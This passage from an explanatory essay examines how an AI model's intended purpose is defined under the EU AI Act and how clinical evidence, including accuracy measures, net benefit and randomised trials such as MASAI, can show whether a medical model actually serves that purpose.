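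One model can also have both roles. In the specification, the output drives the decision below 1 per cent and above 80 per cent, and a dermatologist decides for herself in between. The evidence needs to be strongest at the two ends, which is demanding below 1 per cent. If the clinic followed 300 patients with such low outputs and found no cancer in any of them, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was under 1 per cent. It would have to follow them for some time, because pathologists don't examine moles that haven't been removed.

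### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Stating a model's purpose is mostly good practice for medical researchers, but it has legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act, because many of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Ferrario explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain safety laws, such as those for medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

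The Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The *provider* is, roughly, whoever develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. So the company that sells the model for moles, not the hospital that buys it, declares the model's intended purpose. The company does this in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation.

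A "use" is somewhere between an effect and a purpose function. "Estimating the probability that a mole is malignant, for doctors in skin clinics" seems to fit the definition, but it includes only an effect, a user and a context, not a state of affairs that the estimate is supposed to bring about. Ferrario treats the intended purpose of most high-risk systems as equivalent to their techno-function, which is a kind of effect.

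This matters because the Act defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A company can demonstrate performance with accuracy figures alone if the intended purpose is to estimate a probability, but not if it is to reduce deaths from melanoma. The definition may therefore encourage companies to declare only an effect.

Ferrario describes a dispute over what the intended purpose includes. Two airports want systems that identify passengers by their faces, and a company offers a fast one and a slower, cheaper one with the same accuracy. The company considers them different products. The airport authorities reply that passengers will be queuing anyway, so the extra speed brings no material benefit. The faster system has a better effect without serving the authorities' purpose any better.

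Companies might also declare a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk category. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, raise this worry and argue that a supervisory authority should determine a system's purpose after considering its possible uses. They wrote before the final text of the Act was public, but the definition they criticised is still in it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly address the worry. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Another firm, Gowling WLG, reports that the description of the purpose must be consistent across all of a provider's materials. A company could not, for instance, forbid screening job applicants in its terms and recommend it in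 its advertisements. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that supervisory authorities will certainly take them into account.

The draft guidelines also treat human involvement differently from the FDA, which distinguishes between informing and driving. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. This fits the view that informing and driving differ in action, not purpose. Human oversight is instead a requirement that high-risk systems must meet.

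Most of these requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, and
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that come under the safety laws.

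If the model for moles counts as a medical device, the later date would probably apply to it. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as CMS notes.

### When somebody changes the purpose

A deployer can change what a system is for without altering its parameters. In a hypothetical example from the CEE Legal Matters website, Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but somebody in a company starts using it to screen CVs anyway. Copilot's purpose is now one of the sensitive uses.

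Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that particular system. A lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers without realising it.

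The original provider normally has to help the new one. Under the amended text, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The company in the example could therefore acquire all the duties of a provider without any right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

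So the field for excluded uses warns the user and can also determine who has to supply the evidence if somebody ignores the warning. But it doesn't excuse a provider from thinking about such uses. The Act has a separate term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Patients who photograph their own moles with their phones would be an example.

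If the system was already high-risk, a change of purpose that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment is a *substantial modification*. Ferrario quotes a recital of the Act under which the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

Neither rule covers a change between two purposes that are not high-risk, although such a change can create a misalignment just as easily. If a European hospital bought a forecast of health costs for its budget and then used it to offer the sickest patients extra help, whether it became a provider would depend on whether the new use counts as controlling access to an essential service. The forecast would be unsuitable for the new use either way. If the hospital kept a specification, it would have to change at least the user, the action and the state of affairs sought, and it could then see that the old evidence does not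 support the new entries.

### Models without a purpose of their own

The idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law. MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* remarks that the idea "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Large language models are the best-known kind.

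*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep registers of AI models. Registers of medical devices and pesticides already require a stated intended use, but this is harder to state for a model such as GPT-4, which is trained to predict the next word but used to generate long passages of text. The paper suggests that a developer could simply enter "This model generates strings of text based on prompts".

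Producing strings of text is an effect, and it is so broad that the model can hardly fail to deliver it. A false answer, an insult and a page of nonsense are all strings of text. If the specification states only this effect, nobody could show that the model had malfunctioned, and the model could not be misaligned with its purpose because none is given.

Ferrario says that ChatGPT may be for answering questions, automating workflows and comforting people on a bad day. He separates the system's *techno-function*, generating text from prompts, from its *use-functions*, what it lets users do, and its *social functions*, such as acting as a "virtual therapist". He recommends that providers document all three, list the uses they do not intend, and test how the system behaves in different social roles. He admits that the documentation could easily become too burdensome.

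Writing a specification for each deployment may be more practical. The developer fills in what it knows about the model, and the organisation deploying it fills in the rest. Here are two invented deployments of one language model.

| | Developer's entry | A hospital | A company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text in response to a prompt | A summary of a patient's record that lists every allergy in it | A score for how well each CV meets the written requirements of a job |
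| User and action | Not known | A doctor on night duty reads the summary before prescribing | A recruiter interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores |
| State of affairs sought | Not known | No patient receives a drug to which the record shows an allergy | The company hires people who do the job well |
| Example of a malfunction | The model returns no text | The summary leaves out an allergy | The score ignores a qualification that is in the CV |
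| Example of a misalignment | None possible | The summary is complete but too long to read at night | The written requirements have little to do with doing the job well |

In both deployments, the organisation adds a purpose and also narrows the effect. The hospital can test the model only after deciding that a summary must include every allergy. The developer's results on other tasks may suggest that the model summarises well, but they can't show that it finds the allergies in this hospital's records.

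Stating what a model is for also helps settle who is responsible for it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for general-purpose models, under which anyone who modifies a model using more than one third of its original training computation becomes the provider of a new model. But a company can turn a writing assistant into a recruitment tool with a one-sentence instruction, without any training. The threshold may be a sensible way to decide who documents the model, but it does not measure a change of purpose. Article 25 covers that separately, for systems built on general-purpose models.

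Specifications for each deployment do not handle two cases well. The first is a private person who uses a chatbot for comfort. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so there is no deployer to declare a purpose, and the provider may never have intended the use. The second is an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of agentic and general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. Nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance, but an organisation could still state the result it wants, the records and accounts the agent may change, and the steps that require a person's approval.

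### Limiting models to declared purposes

A specification records what a model is for, but it does not stop anyone from using the model for something else. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to prevent such uses.

The idea comes from data protection. As *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains, European law requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. But the requirement applies only to personal data. A trained model often contains none, and neither does a properly anonymised dataset.

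Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their voices for research. To improve treatment, the researchers train a model that predicts depression and anxiety disorders from speech. They then sell it to an insurance company, which applies it to people who call to ask for a policy. The model contains only anonymous data, so data protection law does not prevent the sale. The callers have to consent to the analysis of their voices, but in practice they have little choice if they want insurance.

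The model has the same effect function in the research and in the insurer's use, since it predicts psychiatric conditions from speech in both. A rule about what models may predict would therefore have to ban both or allow both, and only a rule about purposes can treat them differently.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two such rules. The first would allow people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove what those purposes were, which would prevent the insurer from buying the recordings and training its own model.

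To enforce this, developers would assess how others might use the model, including in ways the developers do not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, they would register the model with an authority in a public database. They would also need the authority's permission before publishing the model for anyone to download. The authority could instead require *hosted access*, in which the developers keep the model on their own computers and let approved users send it inputs. This is probably the strongest part of the proposal, because developers can hardly recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

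The main drawback is that the rules would also stop good uses that nobody had in mind at the start. Doctors used baricitinib for arthritis before they gave it to patients with COVID-19, and a comparable limit on drugs would have ruled out the second use. Data protection law does allow further uses that are compatible with the original one. In reply to a related objection, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that limits can encourage research, since people may be more willing to donate their data if they know that no insurer will profit from it. That seems plausible for psychiatric recordings, but it is less clear for data that nobody would mind sharing.

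It also matters how broadly developers may word the purpose. If the purpose were "medical care", an example given by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a hospital could use the voice model to decide which patients to turn away and claim that it was allocating care. "Helping psychiatrists at this hospital to diagnose depression" would prevent this, but it would also prevent another hospital from using the model in the same way. An authority could avoid both problems by registering the user, the action and the state of affairs sought as separate entries, and allowing a new hospital to adopt all three.

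General-purpose models fit the proposal least well. Their training data may include text from millions of web pages, which people wrote for many different reasons and mostly without any thought of training a model. If developers had to prove the original purpose of all this text, they probably could not train such models. If "publication" counted as the purpose, the proposal would permit almost any use. Restricting particular deployments of these models, such as screening job applicants, seems more workable than restricting the models based on where their data came from.

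## Testing whether the effect serves the purpose

A hospital can check that its model for moles has a sensible purpose, that its output suits the clinic, and that its label does not hide the effects of treatment. In their table of the learning ensemble, Ratti and Zuchowski classify all three checks as negative mechanisms only. Such mechanisms help rule out known failures, but a model could pass all three checks without helping anyone.

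Ratti and Zuchowski also ask for evidence that the effect function facilitates the purpose function, but they don't say what that evidence would be. It would have to show that people get more of what they want by using the model than without it.

### Adequacy for purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that the way to judge a scientific model is to ask whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not how completely it represents the world. For a model *M* and a purpose *P*, she defines adequacy in two ways:

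- *M* is adequate for *P* in a single instance of use if and only if using *M* in that instance results in *P*.
- *M* is adequate for *P* in a type of use if and only if people who use *M* in that way are very likely to achieve *P*.

A type of use has a user, a method and a range of circumstances. In Parker's example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict dangerous rises in sea level. They follow their usual method, in circumstances where their computers have power and the climate is like today's. The specification for the hospital's model for moles lists these three parts as the user, the action and the context of use.

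A model has to suit all of these at once, as well as its target. Parker gives examples of models that fail because they do not. A physical model for teaching may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it, and a set of equations may be very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation in it.

An Oxford experiment, described in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), shows how much the user can affect the result. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Three language models identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. When members of the public used the models to work out what was wrong, they identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or other familiar sources. Participants often left out information or got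 it wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One participant who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital. Another with the same symptoms called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

Parker defends calling a model inadequate when its users describe their headaches badly. This may seem unfair, but Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that type of use, and that changing it may not be the best remedy. The developers could instead give users a list of questions to answer.

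Most of Parker's purposes are to predict or explain something, which makes them effect functions in the vocabulary of artefacts. She also recognises practical purposes. For example, planners in the Rhine delta use a model to predict what different policies would do because they want flood protection and fresh water. *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (Lusk and Elliott, 2022) develops the adequacy view for goals beyond knowledge. We can therefore ask Parker's question about a model twice, first with its effect function as *P* and then with its purpose function.

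In the second case, hardly any of the clinic's patients will die of melanoma this year, with or without the model, so a model that did nothing would be "adequate" for keeping them alive. The purpose therefore has to include a comparison, such as "fewer patients die than would have died without the model". Nobody can observe this in a single patient, who either had the model's help or did not, so researchers have to compare groups.

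### What each kind of test can show

Parker distinguishes direct tests, in which people try a model in a sample of the uses they care about, from indirect tests, in which they try it on something similar. For example, scientists don't want to wait for a nuclear accident to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work around the reactor.

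Measuring accuracy tests a model's effect function directly but its purpose function only indirectly. The table lists four tests, starting with the one that requires the most assumptions.

| Test | What researchers compare | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | Outputs and labels, for cases from the same source as the training data | The model works elsewhere, people act on its output, and the action helps |
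| Accuracy in a new setting | Outputs and labels where people will use the model | People act on the output, and the action helps |
| Net benefit | Correct and incorrect classifications, weighted by how much they matter | People act as planned, and the weights are right |
| Randomised trial of the model in use | What happens to people with and without the model | The measured outcome reflects the purpose, and later use resembles the trial |

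*Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* reports a test of the first kind. The model predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient, with an AUC of 0.89 on held-out data. Staff took a median of 151 minutes to decide on admission, whereas the model, run on the same kind of records, reached a correct prediction in 20 minutes. But this difference was calculated from past records, and a doctor who saw the prediction after 20 minutes might still wait for the blood tests before deciding.

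Moving a model to a new setting can reveal problems unrelated to its parameters. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a system that Australian family doctors used to detect glaucoma. It detected 65 per cent of cases among the 277 people with usable images, but the clinics failed to get usable images for many other participants. The review also covers an app for examining skin lesions, which had an AUC of 0.960 for melanoma in Swedish primary care. Doctors sent every lesion through the standard examinations regardless of the app's output, so the study could not show whether using the app would benefit patients.

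### Net benefit

*Net benefit* puts the two kinds of error on one scale. If a clinic thinks it right to remove a mole once the probability of cancer reaches *p*\*, the threshold formula implies that it regards a needless removal as *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*) times as bad as a missed cancer. Suppose that a policy applied to *n* moles removes TP malignant ones and FP benign ones. Its net benefit is

NB = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*).

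The table shows the calculation for the invented hospital with 1,000 new moles, 50 of them malignant. The last two columns give the net benefit per 1,000 moles. In one column, a missed cancer is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless removal (*p*\* = 4.8%), and in the other as 4 times as bad (*p*\* = 20%). The model's scores are not calibrated, so its cut-offs differ from *p*\*.

| Policy | Cancers removed | Needless removals | Net benefit, 20 times as bad | Net benefit, 4 times as bad |
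|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove no moles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove every mole | 50 | 950 | 2.5 | −187.5 |
| Model, cut-off 0.5 | 47 | 100 | 42 | 22 |
| Model, cut-off 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 39 | 35 |
| Doctors without the model | 46 | 60 | 43 | 31 |

A net benefit of 42 is equivalent to finding 42 cancers with no needless removals. That is far better than removing every mole, but the doctors already achieve 43. Of the two weightings shown, the model does better than the doctors only when a missed cancer is counted as 4 times as bad as a needless removal, and only with the higher cut-off. A developer who compared the model only with removing every mole or removing none would miss this.

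The calculation assumes that finding any cancer does the same amount of good. This was false in the radiotherapy example, where the patients who benefited from treatment were those with the worst prognosis. It also assumes that doctors follow the policy, but a better prediction may not change what they do. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of patients, with or without a model's estimate of the risk of death. The estimates made the clinicians' prognoses more accurate but did not change their main decisions, which were about palliative care and end-of-life planning.

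To find out whether using a model helps, researchers have to let people use it. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes a Danish model developed with data from 18,403 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer and tested on another 806. A hospital then used it to sort 194 patients into four groups by predicted risk of death, and gave the higher-risk groups more intensive care around the operation. Severe complications occurred in 19.1 per cent of the 194 patients, compared with 28.0 per cent of patients who received standard care.

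This is encouraging, but the hospital did not assign patients to the two kinds of care at random. The two groups of patients may have differed, or care may have improved for other reasons. Even if the new care caused the whole difference, the comparison does not show that the predictions were needed, because more intensive care for every patient might have worked just as well.

### A trial in which the model served its purpose

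In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are scarce, so the MASAI trial tested whether a model could reduce their work without missing more cancers. The model gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without the model. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals and the workload.

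| | With the model | Two radiologists, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The rate of interval cancers with the model was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The upper limit of 1.18, an increase of 18 per cent, met that criterion. The model therefore served its purpose if that purpose was to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers.

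The trial doesn't show that the model reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 and chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is correct as a count but suggests that the model caused the difference.

The model also raised sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, when they might have been harder to treat, or would never have harmed the woman. According to Lund University, they were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph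 nodes, so finding them early may well have helped. But screening is meant to prevent deaths, and researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to measure those.

### Better decisions without a measured benefit

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a trial with less clear results at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinics used AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In one case, a yellow signal led a clinician to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. In Parker's terms, the tool was adequate in that instance.

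The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits, and half the clinicians had the tool. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that the clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as deaths or symptoms that did not go away, were 23 per cent less common with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The tool's advice apparently improved decisions, but the researchers could not show that it improved patients' health. Failures were rare in both groups, and Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the study, says that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The tool may help patients by less than this trial could detect. The clinicians' decisions may also have improved less than their notes did, because the tool prompts them to fill gaps in the notes and the panel judged the care from those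 notes.

In another trial, the fault was probably in the use plan. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* reports on 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, the hospital's record system included a prediction of whether the kidney would fail within a year. The researchers tested whether this led to more conversations about treatment after such a failure. Similar shares of patients reported having one, 39 per cent with predictions and 40 per cent without. Feedback from users suggests that many seldom looked at the predictions, and if so, better predictions would have made little difference. The trial was too small, however, to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

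### What can distort a trial

Assigning patients at random makes it unlikely that one group is much younger or healthier than the other. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, agree that medical AI needs randomized trials but point out several ways a trial can still mislead after patients have been assigned.

One is that doctors differ. Most of the trials Genin and Grote reviewed had many patients but few doctors, in three cases only six. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they always work with the model. The chance that all three senior doctors get it is one in eight, and their patients might then do better because of the doctors' experience. Senior doctors also use models differently. In a skin cancer study that Genin and Grote cite, less experienced doctors often accepted a model's diagnosis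 even when they had been confident of their own. Experienced doctors mostly changed their minds only when they were unsure. They rarely gave up a confident diagnosis, and when they did, they tended to end up with a wrong one.

Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first and then deciding at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets the model's help. This compares each doctor's results with and without the model. But a doctor may learn from the model and also treat the patients she sees without it better, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other would avoid this, but would require many clinics.

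Doctors may also try harder because they know they are being compared with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. One trial of a model that detects growths in the bowel tried to prevent such effects by giving the control group a sham model, which drew boxes around bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that the trial exaggerated the real model's benefit because it deliberately distracted the control group. They suggest having a person in another room generate the control group's alerts, or giving every doctor a working model that helps more with some patients than with others. They also want trials to last longer than a few weeks, since doctors need time to learn what a model does well and may later rely on it too much.

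The choice of outcome also matters. A model that finds more growths in the bowel improves diagnosis, but many of these growths may be too small to matter, and finding them can lead to harmful treatment. Genin and Grote therefore consider diagnostic accuracy an insufficient outcome for a trial. The same worry applies to some of the extra cancers found in the MASAI trial, although its main outcome was interval cancers, not the number of cancers found.

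Finally, Genin and Grote think researchers should find out how a model changed what doctors did. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a trial in which a hospital system calculated the risk of blood clots for 19,785 patients and texted doctors when a patient's risk was high. Clots were 46 per cent less common than with conventional prevention, but the share of patients who received appropriate preventive treatment did not rise. Some patients received more intensive drug treatment, and use of mechanical prevention increased, which may explain the result. Another hospital that wanted the same result would need to know which of these changes to copy.

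### Objections to requiring trials

An obvious objection to such trials is that they are expensive. The MASAI researchers needed more than 100,000 women and followed them until December 2025, more than four years after the trial began. AI Consult costs 4 cents per patient, so a trial large enough to prove that it helps could cost far more than using it for years. For a given percentage reduction, an outcome half as common requires a trial about twice as large, so most developers can't afford to test whether their model reduces rare harms.

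Some trials can be built into ordinary work. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a model at two Swedish ambulance centres for use when several patients were waiting for the next ambulance. When a dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, the software randomly showed or hid which one had the highest risk score. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3 per cent of cases with the scores and 62.5 per cent without them. Even so, the trial ran for almost four years and ended with 1,245 of the planned 1,500 cases, partly because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. It also did not measure whether more patients recovered.

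An easier measure of this kind is reasonable when other evidence connects it with the purpose. If trials have shown that treating a disease helps, and a model finds more patients of the same kind, researchers may not need to prove the benefit of treatment again. This does not hold if the model finds different patients, such as people whose growths were too small for the earlier trials. It also makes sense to require more evidence for a model used to decide who gets an operation than for one that reminds a clinician to check a pulse.

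Another objection is that developers keep changing their models. Genin and Grote say they have not discussed models that continue to learn after training, and the problem now also affects models that developers replace. By the time the results of the AI Consult trial appeared in 2026, newer models than GPT-4o were available. Spangler and colleagues froze their model at the start of the main study but retrained it twice, once because its performance seemed at risk of declining and again when the second ambulance centre joined. They changed only the data, not the method. Their result is therefore evidence for a model together with a procedure for updating it, which is arguably what an ambulance centre would want to buy.

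If developers replace the whole model, they can at least run the new one on the cases from the trial and check that its outputs are as good or better. This is an indirect test in Parker's sense. It is fairly strong if users will use the new outputs in the same way, and weaker if the new model is so much better that doctors stop checking it.

Critics can also object, with support from the evidence, that a trial's result holds for only one use plan. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another systematic review, finds that results differ clearly between systems that are part of the staff's routine and those that only issue passive alerts. In one trial it covers, a model prompted clinicians to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent. The review of primary care describes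 a model that flags possible dementia in patient records. When clinics used it alone, 10.3 per cent of patients received new diagnoses, compared with 12.4 per cent under usual care, a difference that chance could explain. When clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients, the figure rose to 15.4 per cent, though the questionnaire may account for most of the increase.

This is a good reason not to call a model "proven" after one successful trial, but not a reason to avoid trials. Parker holds that a model is adequate for a purpose only in some type of use, so a result that holds for one use plan is the kind of evidence a buyer needs. The buyer then has to compare that plan with her own. In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a clinic that wanted the model to read some mammograms alone could not rely on the trial's results.
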